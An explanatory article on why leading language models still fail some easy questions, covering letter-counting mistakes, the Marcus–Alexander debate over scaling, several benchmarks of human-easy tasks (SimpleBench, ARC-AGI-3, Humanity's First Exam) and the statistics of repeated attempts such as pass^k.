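A video by a content creator called Husk, in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", appeared on 13 September 2026, eleven days after GPT-6 came out. Landymore mentions no independent attempt to repeat the conversation, but the OpenAI employee who replied to Husk treated the clip as genuine. Husk asked why the voice mode wouldn't hand the question to a stronger model once a user had objected several times, and the employee called this a "good point".

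People found it most striking that ChatGPT kept to its answer in the video, as it had in the strawberry and blueberry conversations. The repetition makes the video more alarming but adds little evidence. A model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues, so answering "three" once makes it more likely to answer "three" again. Five wrong answers in one conversation are therefore much weaker evidence than five in separate conversations. ChatGPT also sometimes backs down, as it did when the TechRadar reporter questioned its cranberry answer and it admitted a "counting error".

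### Marcus, Alexander and whether larger models outgrow their mistakes

The argument about what such failures mean is older than any of these examples. In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had completed absurdly. Given a prompt in which someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. After the larger GPT-3 came out later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found new failures. One prompt described a thirsty person drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

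In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks them, and four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander described a cycle in which a critic names a trivial task that supposedly requires real intelligence, a bigger model of the same kind solves it a year or two later, and the critic finds another task. Alexander added that Marcus might still be right about language models lacking something, but that none of the listed failures had identified it.

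In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But Marcus thought the general problems remained, because a larger model has only been trained on more word sequences and still has no model of the world the words describe. OpenAI might also have added the published examples to its training data, which it kept secret.

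Davis made the more technical objection that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong, so the comparison couldn't detect questions on which the new model had become worse. Retesting only the failures can also exaggerate improvement if answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers each of 20 questions correctly half the time, at random. It fails about 10 on the first run. If the same model tries those 10 again, it will get about 5 right, as if half of its failures had been fixed. Davis reran the full set of questions from 2020 and found a smaller improvement overall, though the new model did worse on some questions.

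Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, the two critics would find many failures in it. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. So Marcus and Alexander agreed that the listed examples would mostly go away and that new ones would turn up, but they disagreed about whether the mistakes show that a component is missing.

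Alexander argued that such failures don't show that a model lacks some essential component, because people also acquire reasoning gradually. A five-year-old who answered Marcus's questions scored 73%, against 63% for GPT-3, a gap of one and a half answers if she answered all 15. Nobody would say that she lacks some part of the brain that adults have, and on his view, enough shallow pattern-matching turns into a model of the world. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that the failures were evidence, though not proof, and that this evidence came after the field had spent more on scaling than on almost any other idea. He put the probability that human-level AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%.

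GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post correctly. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained it on those prompts. Another had rephrased a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Someone else pointed out that the blog posts contained GPT-3's bad answers but no good ones, so a model that merely copied its training text would not have learned the right answers from them. By then Marcus had moved on to a new failure, on questions about the third word or third letter of something.

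Alexander's other forecast, about pictures, took longer to come true. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a scene such as a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve most problems of this kind, and he bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 a system would get at least three out of five complex prompts right. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recounts that he declared victory in September 2022, but an independent evaluation found that he had not yet won, and the leading generators still fell short in January 2024. He won the bet when ChatGPT with GPT-4o passed in June 2025, after the problem had lasted about three years.

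The record supports Alexander on the examples. It supports him less clearly on the cause, because since GPT-4 developers have made models larger but have also trained them to reason at length and connected them to tools. Marcus had said that using a language model as one part of a larger system with a symbolic memory would count as a paradigm shift, and a model that counts letters by running Python is at least a step in that direction.

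### Tests of human-easy problems over several generations

A commenter on the GPT-4 post suggested that if some class of easy problems will stay hard for language models, a critic should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing. Several groups have since built benchmarks of tasks that people find easier than models do, and each allows some comparison over time.

Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* introduced SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions. A question qualified if at least 10% of high-school students could be expected to solve it with pen, paper and an hour, but some are much easier. In one, a man has to take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that holds him and three other things. He can take everything in one trip, but two leading reasoning models of early 2025 gave the seven crossings of the traditional puzzle, in which he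 can take only one thing at a time.

Salesforce also ran older models and found that reasoning models improved on them by about 30%. Another of its questions suggests how reasoning helps. Asked where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini replied "in the dictionary", which is the usual answer to such riddles but is wrong here. o3-mini's reasoning included the fact that C comes before T, but the model still gave the dictionary answer. At a higher effort setting, o3-mini reasoned for 49 seconds instead of 34 and correctly answered that the place is the calendar.

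SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test with more than 200 questions. Its creator, Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained, described it for Big Think in 2024. In a sample question, Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables that remain on top. The correct answer is zero, but models at the time focused on whether a tomato is a vegetable and mostly answered one or two.

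| Date | Best model | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% |
| Autumn 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7%, but the September scores have made its title out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. At the low end, GPT-4o scored 17.8% and GPT-4o mini 10.7%. Each question has six options, so blind guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o mini's clearly lower score suggests that the questions' traps were steering it towards particular wrong answers.

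The three-point gap between Fable 5.1 and the human average is weak evidence of a real difference, because the human baseline comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if those 225 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225), or about 2.5 percentage points, which puts the true average roughly between 79% and 88%. A handful of earlier participants averaged 92%. Ordinary adults missed one in six questions, which also shows that many of the questions aren't trivially easy.

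Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In early summer Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Later scores in ARC Prize's *Results* include 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

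The last two figures come from the harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard one, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, somewhat better than GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Trouble keeping track of earlier work therefore accounted for much of the apparent inability to work out the games, although even the standard scores are far above any from July.

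A score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, and until April models were compared with the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky run could set that standard, so the foundation replaced it with more typical human play. The change makes the March scores hard to compare with later ones, but it can't explain the rise between July and September. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

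Some current models still have this weakness. In October and November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55%. Many everyday products run on small, cheap models like these, so a failure can remain common in the answers people receive even after the models at the top of the leaderboard no longer show it.

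### Does fixing a famous case fix similar ones?

If every famous failure disappears within a year or two, perhaps none of them was fundamental, or perhaps developers patch the famous cases without fixing the underlying problem. If they only patch the famous cases, newer models should still fail on similar questions that never became famous.

The berry questions are the best evidence for patching. GPT-5 Chat made no mistakes in 100 attempts at "strawberry", which makes an error rate above 3% on that word unlikely, but it often failed at "blueberry". Eight months later, GPT-5.5 answered correctly for "strawberry" but not for "cranberry". minimaxir thinks it likely that the companies put the strawberry question into their training data, and both TechRadar and 9to5Google suspected a hard-coded answer. These are outsiders' guesses. The companies may also have done nothing deliberate, since by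 2025 the web was full of pages explaining that "strawberry" has three r's. Models can learn that a question is famous. When TechRadar's reporter asked xAI's Grok about the car wash, it answered correctly and said that the question had become a popular test.

Training on a famous answer could even do harm, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5 Chat's usual wrong answer for "blueberry" was three, which people had spent a year repeating as the answer for "strawberry". But a habit of answering three would have produced the right answer for "cranberry", and ChatGPT said one or two.

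None of these comparisons included an adequate sample of ordinary words. Suppose GPT-5 Chat counted letters correctly in 98 out of 100 words that weren't already known for tripping up chatbots. Then "blueberry" would be a quirk, and there would be no need to suppose that anyone had patched "strawberry". If it failed on half of them, the flaw would be systematic and "strawberry" would be the exception. Results on two words are too few to tell which is the case, especially since both words became known because chatbots failed on them.

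Other evidence suggests that improvements do carry over to new cases. Most of the models in Woolf's test had no trouble with "blueberry", and Anthropic's Claude models answered by spelling the word out and checking each letter, a method that works for any word. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had just added the originals. SimpleBench keeps most of its questions private, so developers could not easily have trained on them, yet the best score rose from 27% to 86.6%. Developers may have trained on other trick questions, but if that helps models answer unseen ones, the improvement still extends beyond individual cases.

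Both readings are therefore partly right. Models have improved broadly, but one that answers a famous question correctly may still fail similar ones. New failures of the same kind do keep appearing, but this is weak evidence against improvement, because millions of people looking for a failure will find one even if the error rate has fallen a hundredfold. However, Kelly and colleagues found in November 2026 that even the best models still make mistakes on close variants of easy questions they can answer. A fair test of whether a flaw is gone would compare old and new models on fresh questions of the same kind, including questions that the old models got right.

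### What a screenshot leaves out

Most of these cases began as a screenshot or a clip, and few of the people who shared them said how often the chatbot got the question right. Marcus and Davis are an exception. They tested GPT-3 on about 150 examples, using someone else's account because they had no official access, and published all of them, so readers could count the successes.

A screenshot often doesn't identify the model either, and asking the chatbot doesn't help. In Husk's video, the chatbot named the wrong model. On the day GPT-5 came out, a user who had selected GPT-5 couldn't know which model the router had chosen. Screenshots also usually leave out the reasoning effort, any custom instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. Any of these can change the answer, as the one-line fix of June 2024 showed.

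Failures are also easy to stage. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking a screenshot, or tell a chatbot at the start of a conversation to always answer "two" and then crop out that instruction. A link to the complete conversation, which Language Log provided for its December example, rules out the simplest tricks, although custom instructions may remain hidden. Replication by strangers is better protection, and strangers have replicated the strawberry, blueberry and cranberry errors.

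Woolf's test supplies most of the information missing from the screenshots. Woolf recorded the models, the exact wording, the number of attempts and every answer, and the code is public. The answers came in many forms, so Woolf used a second language model to extract the number from each, and found and corrected errors in 0.5% of the extractions. But the test used an API without ChatGPT's instructions or router, so it measures how often GPT-5 Chat fails, not how often ChatGPT users would have seen the wrong answer that week.

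## How often leading models fail easy questions when asked repeatedly

Woolf repeated only two questions. To find out how dependable a model is on easy questions more widely, researchers put many questions to it several times each and summarise the results with two scores. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

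pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It measures what a model can do, and it suits work where someone can check several answers and keep a good one, such as looking for a proof. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are correct. It measures how dependable a model is, which matters more when nobody checks the answers. The two scores are the same for a single attempt, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

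These scores can distinguish between models that look the same on a single attempt. For example, model A might fail at random on 3% of its attempts, whatever the question, while model B always fails the same three questions in every hundred and never fails the others.

| | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| Model B | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

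The user of model A can ask three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. Asking repeatedly doesn't help the user of model B, who would do better to find out which questions the model gets wrong and avoid them.

On a real set of questions, p varies from one question to the next, and pass^k is the average of pᵏ across the questions. Suppose a model always gets one question right and gets another right half the time. Its average on one attempt is 75%, and 0.75⁴ is about 0.32, but its actual pass^4 is (1 + 0.0625)/2, or about 0.53. Variation in p always makes pass^k higher than the average raised to the power k, so a score well above that figure is a sign that the errors are concentrated in certain questions.

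### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind benchmark that includes the coffee mugs, applies pass^k to easy questions. Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit that shared elementary mistakes by newly released models. They used these posts, along with public lists of failures and elementary-level exams, to put together 500 trial prompts, which they sorted into 23 narrow abilities. They then wrote new questions for each ability so that no model could have seen them in training. 321 of these seed questions met their criteria.

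The finished benchmark has 544 prompts covering 20 of the abilities. The mix is uneven. Thirteen families of prompts test whether a model can follow a restriction that goes against its natural way of answering, but only three test arithmetic. One of the published picture questions shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue).

The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without a system prompt, web search or code. On the main score, family pass^4, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of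 sixteen correct answers. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also describes the requirement as sixteen correct answers in a row.

Six runs can yield a score for four attempts because they contain 15 different sets of four. The score is the share of these sets in which every answer is correct, a method from Yao and colleagues' 2024 work on pass^k, which Kelly and colleagues build on. A model with six right answers scores 1. One mistake lowers the score to 5/15, or one third, and two mistakes lower it to 1/15.

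The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the highest single-attempt score, 97.8%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on Humanity's First Exam, which put it outside the top five. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, has the best score on SimpleBench, but the two results don't conflict, because SimpleBench consists of text and most of Humanity's First Exam consists of pictures.

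With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of √(0.924 × 0.076 / 136), or about 2.3 percentage points. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the researchers calculated their margins of error by drawing whole families at random 10,000 times. Drawing single prompts would have made the margins too narrow, because the four prompts in a family resemble one another. Astra's lead over Carbon is too large to be luck, but a gap of two or three points between adjacent models in the ranking could be due to chance.

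### Scattered or concentrated errors

A model with a 97% chance of answering any prompt correctly, independently each time, would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and sixteen in a row 61.4% of the time. The top five models averaged 85.8% on the main score, which requires sixteen, so they do far better than independent errors at a 3% rate would allow.

The same holds for each of the five. Carbon's single-attempt score is between 96% and 98%. Even at 98%, its family score would be 72% if its errors were random, well below its actual 80.5%.

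Astra's figures allow a closer look. A single-attempt score of 97.8% means about 12 wrong answers each time the model goes through all 544 prompts. The family score depends on where those 12 errors fall:

| Where the errors fall | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Every prompt is equally likely to go wrong | 70% |
| 24 prompts in 24 different families go wrong half the time | 83% |
| 12 prompts in 12 different families always go wrong | 91% |
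| All 40 prompts in ten families go wrong 30% of the time | 93% |

Astra's actual 92.4% is too high for the first two patterns but fits the last two. It would also fit many mixtures of those last two. In each of these cases, Astra gets the great majority of families right every time, and nearly all of its failures are in about a dozen families.

Always failing one prompt while correctly answering the three related ones would be a quirk, whereas answering all four unreliably would suggest a systematic flaw.

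Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. The top five models all scored 100%, but this doesn't settle which pattern is right because the description can be read in two ways. If a model must get each of the four prompts right at least once, Astra has no prompts that it always fails, and the pattern with ten shaky families is the better guess. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model could fail the same prompt every time and still score 100%. The weakest model scored at least 98.5%, which is easier to explain on the second reading. A count of correct answers for each prompt would show which pattern is right.

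Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1. They present it as the distance between a model's ceiling and its floor, and it shows that the weak models fail mostly on families where they sometimes succeed. It is less useful for comparing models, because almost every model is near 100% on the first score, which makes the gap little more than 100 minus family pass^4.

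### What the selection of questions does to the rates

All of these scores are lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because each seed question had to have been missed by at least one of five models. Kelly and colleagues used GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model tried each question four times in May or June 2026, and one wrong answer in those twenty attempts was enough, even if it came from Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

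A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a filter can raise the measured error rate. Suppose models have a 20% error rate on 1% of easy questions and a 0.1% error rate on the other 99%. Their overall error rate is about 0.3%. Keeping only the questions that produce at least one error in twenty attempts retains nearly all of the first group and 2% of the second. The error rate on the retained questions is 6.8%, more than twenty times the overall rate, even though the models are the same.

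Most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested in November were newer than the five used to select the questions, which reduces the effect of that selection. Still, an error rate of 2% to 4% on this benchmark is compatible with a rate far below 1% on the easy questions people ask every day. The comparison between one attempt and sixteen is less affected, because both scores come from the same prompts.

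Google has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so developers can't train on the answers. It is also running a competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the benchmark. If they do, the benchmark will stay difficult by design, and comparing scores from different versions won't show whether models have become more dependable.

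People also miss some of these questions. Faisal reports that four raters answered each seed question, and that a question was kept only if at least three of them were correct. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with 96% to 98% for the best models. If that average covers only the questions that were kept, more than a third of those questions had one wrong answer among the four. A person who had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, with errors falling at random, would get sixteen in a row right only 21% of the time, barely more often than the weakest model.

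That comparison is probably unfair to people, because raters working through a long list of dull questions make careless mistakes that most would catch on a second look. But the figures are evidence against the idea that any adult would score 100% on the exam. They are consistent with the weaker claim that the best models make fewer mistakes than a person in a hurry, but still make some that a person who double-checked would not.

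### Why most of the errors concern pictures

Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of the wrong answers current models gave as errors of visual perception. The models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%.

Part of this comes from the make-up of the exam, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include a picture. If pictures were no harder than text, they would account for about 58% of the errors. A share of 73% means that models fail prompts with a picture roughly twice as often as prompts without one. The ratio may be somewhat higher, since a model can also see a picture correctly and then reason badly about it. Text still accounts for a good part of the failures.

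Extra reasoning helps less with pictures, probably because writing about a picture doesn't give the model a better version of it. When a model spells out "seventeen", its later passes can use the separate letters, which are easier to work with than what the first pass had. A picture, however, is encoded as a fixed set of vectors before the reasoning starts. If those vectors don't clearly show which of two mugs has steam above it, more reasoning won't make them clearer. A wrong description also becomes part of the text that the model reasons from.

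A model with the right tools could crop the picture and enlarge the part it is unsure about, which would produce new vectors with more detail. The exam bans code, so models can't do this. The exam's results on pictures may therefore understate what the same models can do in a product that provides such tools.

Earlier models had this weakness too. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models on seven tasks with simple shapes. The tasks included judging whether two circles overlapped, counting the crossings of two lines, and naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged under 60% on these tasks, while a person would be expected to score 100%.

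Most of the errors disappeared when the researchers moved the shapes further apart, so the models could recognize circles and lines. They failed when the answer depended on exact positions in a crowded space. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of the four commercial models, so Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the image encoders of openly available ones. These probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal state, could recover the information the tasks required. The open models' encoders had therefore often kept the detail, but their language models failed to use it.

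The models of late 2026 may not fail for the same reason as those of 2024, but position and counting were the weak points then, and they are the two largest groups of errors in Humanity's First Exam. A pattern this stable across companies and model generations suggests a systematic flaw rather than a collection of unrelated quirks. Part of the cause of the counting errors may have little to do with vision, since models also have a limited counting capacity (the longest row of identical items that a model can usually count exactly) when the items are text.

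### When the question is at fault

When a model fails a question on every run, the answer key may be wrong. Such faulty questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as its score approaches 100%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined fifteen older benchmarks to find out how many of the remaining errors were the models' own.

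Developers had largely stopped using benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which the leading models scored about 95%. The common view was that the remaining 5% was noise in the answer key. Once the benchmark was considered solved at 95%, nobody had a reason to find out whether a model could reach 100%.

Vendrow and colleagues gave several leading models samples of 100 to 600 questions from each benchmark. Whenever at least one model disagreed with the answer key, a person reviewed the question. They corrected the key if it was the only problem, and threw out questions that were unclear or contradictory. They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

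Many questions were faulty. One word problem stated that someone had 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the answer key gave 2. Another mentioned ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. A reading test included the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had made by changing one word of a sensible question. The faults required removing 86 of 250 questions from the reading benchmark HotpotQA and 352 of 600 questions about photographs.

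On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. The common view was therefore largely right about the noise but wrong about the remaining failures, since on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model got everything right. In one of the remaining questions, someone stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Asked whether "it" means the pen or the coffee, most of the models wrongly chose the pen, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

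The cleaned sets also made patterns easier to see. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a score far below that suggests the models could tell which event came first but picked the wrong one. This is much better evidence of a systematic flaw than the pen and coffee examples, because the pattern covers a class of questions and predicts which wrong answer the models will give.

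Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss faulty questions. Nobody inspected a question if every model's answer matched the key, even though the models could all have interpreted an ambiguous question the same way. Their counts of faulty questions are therefore minimums. The cleaned sets are also small. A model that correctly answers all 274 questions left from the GSM8K sample could still have an error rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would answer them all correctly about 6% of the time.

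All of the models dated from January 2025 or earlier, so their individual failures are weak evidence about current models. The lesson about faulty questions still applies to Humanity's First Exam. Its requirement that three of four raters agree with the key should catch plain mistakes, but a question can pass even if one rater in four reads it differently. For example, someone might reasonably disagree about which mugs are at the front of a picture. A handful of such questions among the dozen troublesome families would noticeably change what Astra's score means.

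### Is there a level of difficulty without errors?

People can still rely on a tool they know makes mistakes if it makes them only above some level of difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues looked for such a level. They compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reorganising information, and ranked the questions by how hard people find them.

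The models made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, but even the newer models were not error-free on any range of easy questions. They had improved mostly on the hard ones. They also avoided fewer questions than the older models, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. People checking the output often accepted these wrong answers. The newest of these models came from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. Humanity's First Exam suggests that errors on easy questions have since become much rarer but have not quite disappeared.

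Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measures the error-free range directly, using size in place of human difficulty. Take a task in which every problem has a size, such as the number of digits in a string. Starting from the smallest problems, test the model on all of them, without sampling. The zero-error horizon is the largest size n such that the model solves every problem up to and including n. In symbols, if Tₙ is the set of all problems of size n or less and C is the set that the model answers correctly,

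ZEH = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}

The model gets at least one problem of size n + 1 wrong, and Sato publishes such a problem with each result so that readers can try it. The definition uses greedy decoding, so each problem needs only one run.

Sato tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on four tasks. Two of them are easy enough for most adults:

| Task | Horizon | First recorded failure | GPT-5.2's answer |
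|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s in a string odd or even? | 4 digits | 11000, which has two | odd |
| Do the brackets in a string pair up? | 10 characters | a string of 11 brackets, which do not | yes |
| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,414 | 10,314 |

The fourth task was to find the fewest colours needed to colour a small network of points so that linked points differ, and its horizon was four points. The bracket error is surprising because an odd number of brackets can never all pair up, so counting the 11 brackets would have been enough to show that the string was unbalanced.

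The paper's title overstates what the first result shows. There are 32 binary strings of five digits, and a horizon of 4 means that GPT-5.2 failed at least one of them. It might have answered the other 31 correctly. The horizons are also hard to compare. A horizon of 4 on the first task requires 30 correct answers, which a model with an error rate of several percent could produce by luck. A horizon of 10 on the brackets task requires 2,046, and a horizon of 126 in multiplication requires 15,876. The multiplication result is impressive, and few adults could work out 127 × 82 in their heads.

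The amount of reasoning also matters. The prompt in the multiplication test told the model to answer with only the integer, which left no room for visible working, and Sato describes the task as mental arithmetic. The results therefore mainly reflect quick answers. A model can also reason in hidden text before it replies, so anyone who repeats the test on a newer model should hold the reasoning effort constant as well as the prompt.

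Reasoning did not remove the bracket error, however. In January 2026, Sato put the question to GPT-5.2-Thinking, the chat version that reasons before answering, and it often gave the wrong answer. Sato takes this as a sign of a fundamental weakness, since the failure also appeared in a different setting and with different prompts. That suspicion is reasonable, but Sato gives no failure rate for this test, and bracket strings are only one kind of item. Counting failures on other odd-length strings would be a stronger test.

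A single mistake is enough to set the horizon, so the measure is very sensitive. Sato gives the example of a model with a horizon of 100 and a slightly altered copy that fails one problem of size 10, which drops its horizon to 9. Sato considers this sensitivity an advantage when the horizon is used as an alarm. But the sensitivity also makes a flaw harder to tell from a quirk, because failing a single odd item has the same effect as a general inability.

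The wording of the prompt can also change the horizon. Sato tried five phrasings of the multiplication task on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the phrasing (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network). With the 7-billion-parameter model, it stayed at 21 or 22 across all five.

The errors were more informative than the horizon. Sato gave Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes every multiplication up to 99 × 99. The smallest model gave 2 as the answer to 1 × 1. The next one up gave 42 for 1 × 21, although it had solved everything up to 20 × 20, which suggests it had memorised a multiplication table with an entry missing. The 32-billion-parameter model first failed at 34 × 29, where it gave 1,006 instead of 986. The last digit is right and the answer is off by 20, which is consistent with a carrying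 mistake.

This change appeared across the whole set. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, an error typical of long multiplication, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. The correlation between a model's success on a multiplication and how often it appears in a large sample of web text fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Carrying hurt the larger models more, relative to their other results.

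Sato concludes that the larger models rely less on memory and more on something like a procedure. The evidence is indirect, since a network can make errors that look like carrying mistakes without carrying anything. But the distinction affects which failures an observer can predict. Memorised answers have gaps wherever the training text had few examples, and finding one gap doesn't help much in locating the next. A procedure that sometimes drops a carry fails on a recognisable class of problems. The larger Qwen models make far fewer errors, and their remaining errors look more like the result of a systematic flaw.

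## Experiments that alter familiar puzzles, pictures and everyday choices

Repeating a question shows how often a model gets it wrong, but not why. To investigate why, researchers change a detail in a question with a well-known answer so that the question stays easy but that answer becomes wrong. Then they look at which wrong answers the model gives. If a picture shows a dog with five legs and a model answers four, it may have miscounted. If it answers four for a hundred such pictures and never three or six, it is probably giving the number of legs dogs usually have.

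Researchers also use variants with the same logic and difficulty. A model that has learned the logic should do about equally well on all of them.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

A well-known puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the difference in size between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two groups would be empty and the difference between them would be zero. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and changes of three can never bring 2 or 4 to zero.

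Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The researchers call the result an "unpuzzle". They made 97 of them from puzzles that are common on the internet and gave both versions to ten models:

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
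|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |

Every model did worse on the unpuzzles, the easier versions, than on the original puzzles. The four models that reason before they answer scored highest on the unpuzzles. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

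Four annotators read the solutions and noted where a model had used material that belonged only to the original puzzle. They found such material in 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 wrong answers, and 20 of those reproduced the old solution almost completely. One unpuzzle adapts the Linda problem, a test of human judgement. In the original, people read that Linda is a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. In the unpuzzle, the model is told that Linda is active in the movement and must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 chose bank teller and explained the fallacy from the original problem.

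Reasoning borrowed from the familiar version of a puzzle can also lead to a correct answer. o1 correctly answered that all 47 chameleons could turn maroon, but only because the impossibility proof from the original puzzle didn't rule it out. It never described a series of meetings that would make it happen.

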